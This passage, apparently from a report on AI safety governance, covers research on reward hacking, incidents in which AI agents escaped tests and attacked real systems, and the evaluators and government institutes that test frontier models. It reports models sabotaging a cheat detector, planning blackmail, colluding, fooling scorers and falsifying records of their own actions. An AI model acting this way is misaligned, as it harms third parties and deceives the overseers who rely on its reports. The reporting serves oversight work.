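Anthropic's best argument for itself is the research that only a frontier company can do. For one study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks from the development of Claude, as IBTimes UK explains in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

The researchers first gave the model documents describing ways to cheat. For example, a program can exit with the code that means "success", so that tests appear to have passed when they never ran. They then trained the model on real tasks where such tricks worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point in training it also began to do harmful things that nobody had taught it. When asked to help write a program for detecting cheats, it deliberately weakened the program in 12%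 of attempts. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the bad behaviour remained in programming tasks.

The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. They think a model that cheats against instructions learns to act like someone who breaks rules, whereas one that has permission learns only how to cheat. Anthropic said it had begun to use the method in training Claude.

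An outside researcher could have taught an open model to cheat on invented tasks and seen something similar. But sceptics could have objected that the tasks were artificial, and no outsider could have shown that the effect arose in the tasks a company actually uses. However, Anthropic had to teach the model the tricks first, so the study doesn't show that a normal training run would produce the same result.

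Inside access also lets researchers examine what happens within a model as it misbehaves. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* describes work on an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, the model learned that a fictional company was about to replace it and that the company's technology chief was having an affair, and it planned to blackmail him. The researchers found a pattern of activity they labelled "desperation", which rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. Such a pattern could eventually serve as a warning even when a model's written reasoning looks harmless, but one laboratory scenario is far from enough to show that the warning would be reliable.

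Since 2024, Anthropic has shared some of its resources through a fellowship. It pays people from outside the company for several months, gives them mentors and money for computing, and expects them to publish. Fellows mostly use open models and services that anyone can buy. One group, including Alex Cloud and Minh Le, gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write only lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model also began to prefer owls, as long as both had started from the same base model. The finding matters because companies often train one model on another's output and assume that filtering the text makes this safe. The researchers did not need unreleased versions of Claude, which somewhat weakens the founders' claim that important safety research requires a frontier company. Anthropic later hired many of the first fellows, so the programme brings researchers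 into the company as well as the field.

### Incidents on real systems

AI companies know more about their own models than anyone else does, and they must also decide what to reveal when those models do harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

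By September the company had searched far more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The article attributes the incidents to the models being falsely told they were in a simulation, not to a decision to escape.

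Anthropic published evidence against this explanation. Its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The company released the transcript for others to study and said such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

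A further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, followed on 9 October. Anthropic had found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The October report weakened the reassurance that Anthropic had given a month earlier, because the false tip was not a cyberattack and some of the other cases came from the company's own everyday use of Claude.

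One of Anthropic's models had sent a tip to the police. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, and the police had marked the tip as spam, but the company had taken about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic keeps records of everything its models do, but it had evidently not read them closely enough to notice the tip sooner. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors tests as they run, blocks a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, and alerts a person.

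Anthropic was more forthcoming about its incidents than Google was about Gemini's break-ins. It volunteered findings that contradicted its own earlier account. But nobody outside the company could have checked the 481 million transcripts, so the public still depends on Anthropic to look for such incidents and count them honestly.

### Too close to effective altruism?

Anthropic's IPO revived an argument over whether the company or the effective altruism (EA) movement had captured the other. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that its shares would bring the movement billions of dollars. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, made a similar complaint about the company's newly rich employees. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’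 went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration also attacked the movement, for promoting AI "doom".

Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the influence runs the other way, from AI companies to the movement. He says the movement has grown too close to these companies, and too willing to hand the future to AI, to lead any effort to stop them. This is the more important criticism for AI risk research, because the movement trained and paid so many of the people who might otherwise criticise Anthropic.

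Anthropic and Open Philanthropy have close ties. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025 and worked on the revision that removed the promise to pause. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, moved the same year to help design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses whether people worried about AI safety should work at such companies. Carlsmith wrote that he spoke only for himself, but disclosed that before publishing the essay he had shown it to the communications staff of both organisations, which had an obvious interest in the question.

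In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argued that the company's warnings were sincere. He pointed out that many AI company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. This is a convincing answer to people who think the warnings are advertising, but it doesn't resolve Williams's objection, since people who sincerely fear AI can still have a conflict of interest if they own shares in the company.

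The movement does not uniformly support the company. Moskovitz also funds MIRI, and some of the company's harshest critics write on the movement's forums. Dissent inside the company is harder to observe. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and published his letter to colleagues. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including within Anthropic, and that people there faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name a decision that this pressure had changed.

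## METR, Redwood Research and other outside evaluators

The public had to trust Anthropic's count of its models' unintended actions because, as with any test a company runs on its own unreleased models, nobody outside could repeat it. University laboratories were poorly suited to checking such tests, since companies usually wanted results within days, under a confidentiality agreement and just before a release. A new kind of nonprofit, the third-party evaluator, took on the job. These groups test a developer's models or review its safety claims without working for the developer, and METR is the best known.

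### From theory to testing

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that worked mainly on theory. Beth Barnes, who had also been at OpenAI, built a second team there to test what language models could do. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, her team checked whether the model could earn money, copy itself to other computers and keep people from shutting it down, and found that it could not. But OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that the testers never had the final version and could not train the model further for these tasks.

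Barnes's team became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023 and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. It was in a weaker position than an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that it had run informal pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but did not yet have formal arrangements or any commitment of access. METR had also prototyped the idea behind policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so it was testing companies partly against its own idea.

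METR's founder, Barnes, had ties to OpenAI, a company she would be testing. She wrote that she had signed its secret non-disparagement agreement when she left, and that she later sold all her shares in the company to minimise any conflict with METR's work.

Other groups specialised in particular dangers. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes among the outsiders that had tested early versions of its o3 model.

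### One evaluation, from agreement to publication

METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how these evaluations work. METR first signed a standard confidentiality agreement. OpenAI then provided the final version of the model, a second version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's programming tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks (METR, 2026).

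METR used the model through an API, sending requests to OpenAI's computers and receiving the answers, so the model never left OpenAI. This protects the company's model, but it also lets the company read the evaluator's test questions, and the company might later train a model on them, even by accident. AVERI, an evaluator run by the former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage, has tried to avoid this problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google could not see, while Google kept the model hidden from AVERI. The arrangement still depended partly on trusting Google.

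The main test measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task that the model completes in 50% of attempts. If h is 10 hours and k is 1, the model should succeed at a quarter of the tasks that take people 30 hours.

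GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and its time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts. eWeek (2026) reported a horizon of 11.3 hours if they counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, though the higher figure is beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable. METR published both figures, whereas a company could have published only the one that suited it. Publishing both was useful because the 24-fold difference was probably more informative than either figure alone.

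Evaluators often have very little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects published figures for individual models. The table also includes the period of METR's first joint review of several companies.

| What was tested | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about 1 week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research | less than 1 week |
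| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Internal models of four companies, February–March 2026 | METR | 4 weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

In a week or two, an evaluator can find out what a model does on a set of tasks but can hardly establish how the company trained it, so METR relies on the developer for that information. METR based the conclusions of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's assertions about the model's expected abilities and the pressures it had faced in training.

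METR disclosed at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. This gave OpenAI a veto over an evaluation of its own model. OpenAI evidently did not use it to hide the cheating, but readers cannot compare the published report with the draft.

METR cannot compel a company to grant access, and the public may never find out that a company refused. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, they discuss it by codename, and staff are not supposed to use non-public information to comment on a company. Companies would probably not give METR access without such rules. The rules also mean that a careful company that cooperates can attract more criticism than one that never responds to METR.

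METR has since tried to examine whole companies. It announced the change in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and in early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including unreleased ones. In the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to its conclusions. This statement is a modest safeguard because, although METR can't publish what a company has cut, it can leave the statement out, and an attentive reader would notice.

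### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. Redwood, a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2021, is best known for work on AI control. Its researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers and look for safeguards that would work even if it is. For example, a weaker but trusted model can read everything a stronger one does and pass suspicious actions to a person.

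In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, described the terms of their investigation in more detail than evaluators usually do. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models.

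OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and they were to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. They were not to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its remedies were adequate, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The scope also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, though it agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms in general.

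The original plan was a single two-day visit. At that point the investigators had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They questioned the selection in their first two private reports, and OpenAI invited them back each time. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 records, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board. Their criticism improved the evidence, which is a good argument for letting evaluators return.

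They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. These agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained a falsified step.

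The outside report ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complained that OpenAI had quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning, whereas the outside investigators had quoted it. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts, down from more than a hundred in their private report, but without the investigation the public might have seen none.

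The investigators' main difficulty was that they had more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

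The limits on scope also mattered. The outside evaluators' questions largely left out what OpenAI had known before the breach, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on. For a public deciding how far to trust OpenAI, this is at least as important as how the agents organised themselves.

In a footnote, the investigators admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this worry had "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", though they stood by their conclusions. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, praised the work but objected that future access depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the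 kind of access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, which doesn't require an invitation from the airline.

### Who paid for the investigation

OpenAI paid no fee, so donors in effect paid for an investigation it had asked for. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving had helped start Redwood and had given it $36 million in November 2025. That is more than the $30 million Coefficient Giving had once granted OpenAI. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

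The organisations were connected through people as well as money. Cotra had led the funder's technical AI safety programme before she joined METR, as Patel (2026) mentions in *Ajeya Cotra*. Greenblatt now appears on METR's staff list. OpenAI had brought in two organisations whose people knew one another well and had learned the subject in the same circles. This probably helped them to understand a complicated incident in six days, but it also made it less likely that one of them would question something the other two took for granted.

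### Evaluators inside the companies

After the incident, Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which had arisen much earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company before its release, and the risk depends on how well the company monitors it. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo concluded that evaluators needed to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

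In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for such embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them employee-level access. Within a week, on 18 September, a network of evaluators published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It set five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent. AI companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
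2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators must be free to publish their methods, findings and terms, and to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and funding must continue after such results.
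5. Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for her research on bias in face recognition. People in both AI safety and AI ethics evidently agreed that companies should not judge themselves.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise, since OpenAI offered the groups only "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers. METR may set its own priorities, but only within one agreed training run, OpenAI's largest so far.

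Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, far longer than outside testers had before. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly, whereas METR's usual confidentiality rules do not ensure that such a refusal becomes public.

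Goodfire, the fourth group, fits the letter's conditions least well. The company studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Declining is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that sells its skills to the company it assesses has a financial reason to please that company.

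Evaluators with full access would still need rules on how often to report and whom to warn. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. An arrangement like Apollo's, with two reports over four months, would come close to this pace but would not provide continuous oversight.

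### The same donors and the same people

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman accepted that evaluators should be independent but doubted that the forum's twelve member organisations were. He mapped their funders and staff and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would feel if BP and Shell were supervised by groups funded by a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". He argued that putting a nonprofit between investor and evaluator doesn't necessarily remove the investor's influence, and that independence also depends on whether the public can believe in it.

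He applied a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff are to list every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it removes conflicts where it can and discloses the rest. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies.

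These rules are stricter than those of many academic fields, but they mainly cover employees. METR cannot accept $1,000 from an Anthropic engineer, yet it lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began with money from the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn, as a supporter. An early investor can stand to lose far more than an engineer if Anthropic's reputation suffers. But METR's other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI institute, so no single investor could easily threaten its existence.

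People involved in the forum replied to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the forum had published in December 2025. He was not persuaded, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists what the standard's checklist leaves out. The checklist asks whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

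Bak-Coleman gave examples. When METR assessed Anthropic shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist still correctly recorded that nobody worked for both. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire, competes with the company Goodfire is now assessing. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist required. But a reader who knows about the talks still can't tell whether they softened the assessment, and taking that evaluator off the project would have been safer.

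Bak-Coleman did not identify any finding that a donor had altered, and his argument doesn't require one. The available evidence suggests that the need for access puts more immediate pressure on evaluators than funding does. The investigators at OpenAI admitted that concern about future invitations had affected their drafting, and new donors would not have removed that concern. If government money replaced all of Coefficient's funding, companies would be just as free to choose their evaluators.

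A separate attack came from the political right. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared evaluators to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, and called them "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts". It objected to the political opinions of METR's chief executive and to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets much of its funding from the federal government. The foundation feared that people who define "safe" AI would gain power over what AI systems say.

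That fear is reasonable about some kinds of AI regulation but fits METR's work poorly, because whether an agent broke into another company's computers is not a partisan question. The foundation and Bak-Coleman describe much the same network of investors, charities and evaluators, but Bak-Coleman worries that the evaluators will be too kind to the companies, while the foundation worries that they will exaggerate the danger to gain influence. More people who can check the evidence would help with both problems.

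### When the law requires an audit

So far, companies have given evaluators access voluntarily, and donors have paid most of the cost. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The developers would probably pay for these audits, as companies pay for audits of their accounts.

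Financial auditing shows the danger of this arrangement. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, required independent directors to choose the auditor, and created a board to inspect audit firms. It also made members of an audit team wait a year before taking certain senior financial jobs at a client. AEF-1 has no comparable rule on job offers.

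It may be better still if the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and a colleague tested this on polluting factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally hired their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money alone mattered.

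METR refuses company money, which would put it in an odd position under an audit law. It could leave the audits to commercial firms with fewer scruples and perhaps less skill. It could audit for free, but then charities would be paying some of the world's most valuable companies' cost of complying with the law. Or it could accept fees through a common fund like the one in Gujarat, if a state set one up.

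AI auditors also lack the detailed, established rules that accountants use to check a company's books. An accountant can refuse to approve the books, and investors and lenders take such a refusal very seriously. There is still no agreed definition of a safe model or an adequate safeguard, so two honest AI auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. A developer that could choose between them would have a reason to hire the more lenient one.

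## The UK AI Security Institute: safety researchers in the civil service

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, the first state body of its kind. Taxpayers fund it, so a minister can close it but a donor or developer cannot. Although AISI is part of the government, it cannot force AI companies to let it in, and neither can METR, which tests many of the same models. An audit law would give outsiders access without the companies' consent.

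### From industrial policy to Bletchley Park

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and the taskforce was supposed to help Britain build and adopt them as well as make them safe. The taskforce became mainly a safety project under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whom Sunak appointed to run it in June. Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times in April, "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He agreed to sell his stakes in companies that built foundation models.

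Hogarth said that when he arrived, the department employed only one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI. He turned to people who had worked on the risks for years. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined his advisory board, and the testing team that later became METR was one of the first partners. The £100 million was meant to cover more than one year, but it was more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023.

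Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Neither the declaration nor the testing agreement was legally binding. Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent institute.

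The movement's ideas reached Downing Street within months of ChatGPT's release, after twenty years of hardly any interest from politicians. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, a week before they signed the statement on extinction. He also wanted Britain to have an international role in AI, and it could lead on safety without a frontier company of its own. Whatever his motives, the institute has outlasted two changes of prime minister and one of governing party. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, a Labour prime minister, publicly credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it.

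### Two careers

In less than ten years, Jade Leung worked on much the same problem for a university, a company and a government. She studied for a doctorate at Oxford and helped build the AI governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute. She then led the governance team at OpenAI and joined the British taskforce in 2023. She became AISI's chief technology officer and later also the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, stay on as vice-chair, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

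Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and then DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. In 2018, he, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two of the systems debate. If the two disagree about the result of a 1,000-step calculation, for example, the judge asks each for its result at the halfway point. If those results match, the mistake is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Ten such questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check by hand.

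Few real questions divide so neatly, and a dishonest system can hide its mistake in an argument too complicated for its opponent to work through. Irving was still working on this problem at AISI, where he and his colleagues published a new form of debate in 2025. He had pursued the same research question at three employers, which is fairly good evidence that he chose it himself. By 2026 he was leading Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient Giving was considerably larger than AISI's annual spending.

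### Money, pay and access

The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid it about as much every twelve hours as the institute's annual budget. The institute also has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers, which are part of a programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It describes itself as a startup inside the government, but it is formally a directorate of the science and technology department, which is also responsible for attracting AI companies to Britain.

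Ordinary civil service pay would not have attracted people from OpenAI. AISI has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, about half of it an allowance on top of the normal salary. The law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit through open competition, but the commission that enforces it can allow exceptions for urgent or specialist posts, and AISI has used these exceptions to recruit. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though companies pay more. Some of its recruits could earn many times as much at a frontier lab, so the work must be a large part of the attraction. A government researcher can see unreleased models from several competing companies, which hardly any company employee can.

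AISI sees those models only because the companies let it. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but AISI still cannot compel a company to share one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. This mattered in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official as saying this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month it had not submitted one, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

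The White House reversed its position after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that developers could again give Britain early access without going against the Trump administration. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models. The practical loss was small, but the dispute showed that AISI's access depended on a foreign government as well as on the companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had no power to order developers to withhold a system, but he told them that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

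The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test models that anyone can download without needing anyone's permission. It found that the best of these were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If a company permanently denied AISI access to its models, AISI could still learn roughly what those models had been able to do half a year earlier. That would help in preparing defences but not in deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

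### Testing Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's best-known evaluation is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

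Real attackers have to do many such things in a row. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. If every step were equally hard and the outcomes were independent, the chance of finishing would be

P(complete attack) = p^32

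where p is the chance of completing one step. A model that managed each step 73% of the time would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. To finish in three attempts out of ten, it would need to succeed at about 96% of the steps it tried. In practice, some steps are harder than others and a model can try again, but the formula shows why high scores on short exercises reveal little about a long attack.

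Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker with more money could probably get further.

The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office computers, so the simulation didn't really test its skill with the machinery.

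Ten attempts are also very few, and with three successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six could have been luck, but the new version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

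The first results had political effects within eight days of Anthropic's announcement. On 15 April two ministers reported AISI's estimate in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. The ministers asked companies to discuss the danger at board level and adopt the government's basic security standard. On 21 April the communications regulator, Ofcom, cited the evaluation in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) and told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models, in line with their legal duties.

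Kendall and Jarvis's letter said AISI had found the model "substantially more capable" at attacks than any it had tested before, while Black's called it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting weaknesses. AISI's own phrase, "a step up", could mean either. The advice was mostly what the government already gave about ordinary hackers, and neither letter contained any request to Anthropic, which had restricted the model before AISI published. Still, ministers could base their public warning on their own scientists' tests instead of having to rely on the claims of a company with a product to sell.

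Such tests are themselves risky, because AISI gives models access to the open internet and turns off some of their safety filters to see what they could do in the hands of a criminal. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test. A week later, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent had acted without permission against real people and organisations online. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI disclosed the incident faster than Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins, which took months, but the same mistake is more awkward for an institute that exists to protect the public from it.

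### From safety to security

When the institute opened, the government said it would explore all the risks of AI, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control. Labour won power in July 2024, and on 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* noted that he made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, three days after an AI summit in Paris. At that summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had said that the AI future would not be won by hand-wringing about safety.

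Kyle told the chair of a Commons committee in a letter that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (UK Parliament, 2025). The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other bodies were dealing with. The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The government was therefore promoting a company while strengthening the body that tests its models.

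Kyle and his critics disagreed about how much had changed. In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focused on", and Hogarth, by then its chair, agreed. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* predicted that the institute would stop working on bias, free speech and the risks of AI itself and focus on cybersecurity and crime instead.

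| Topic | Announced in 2023 | Kyle's letter, 2025 | Work since then |
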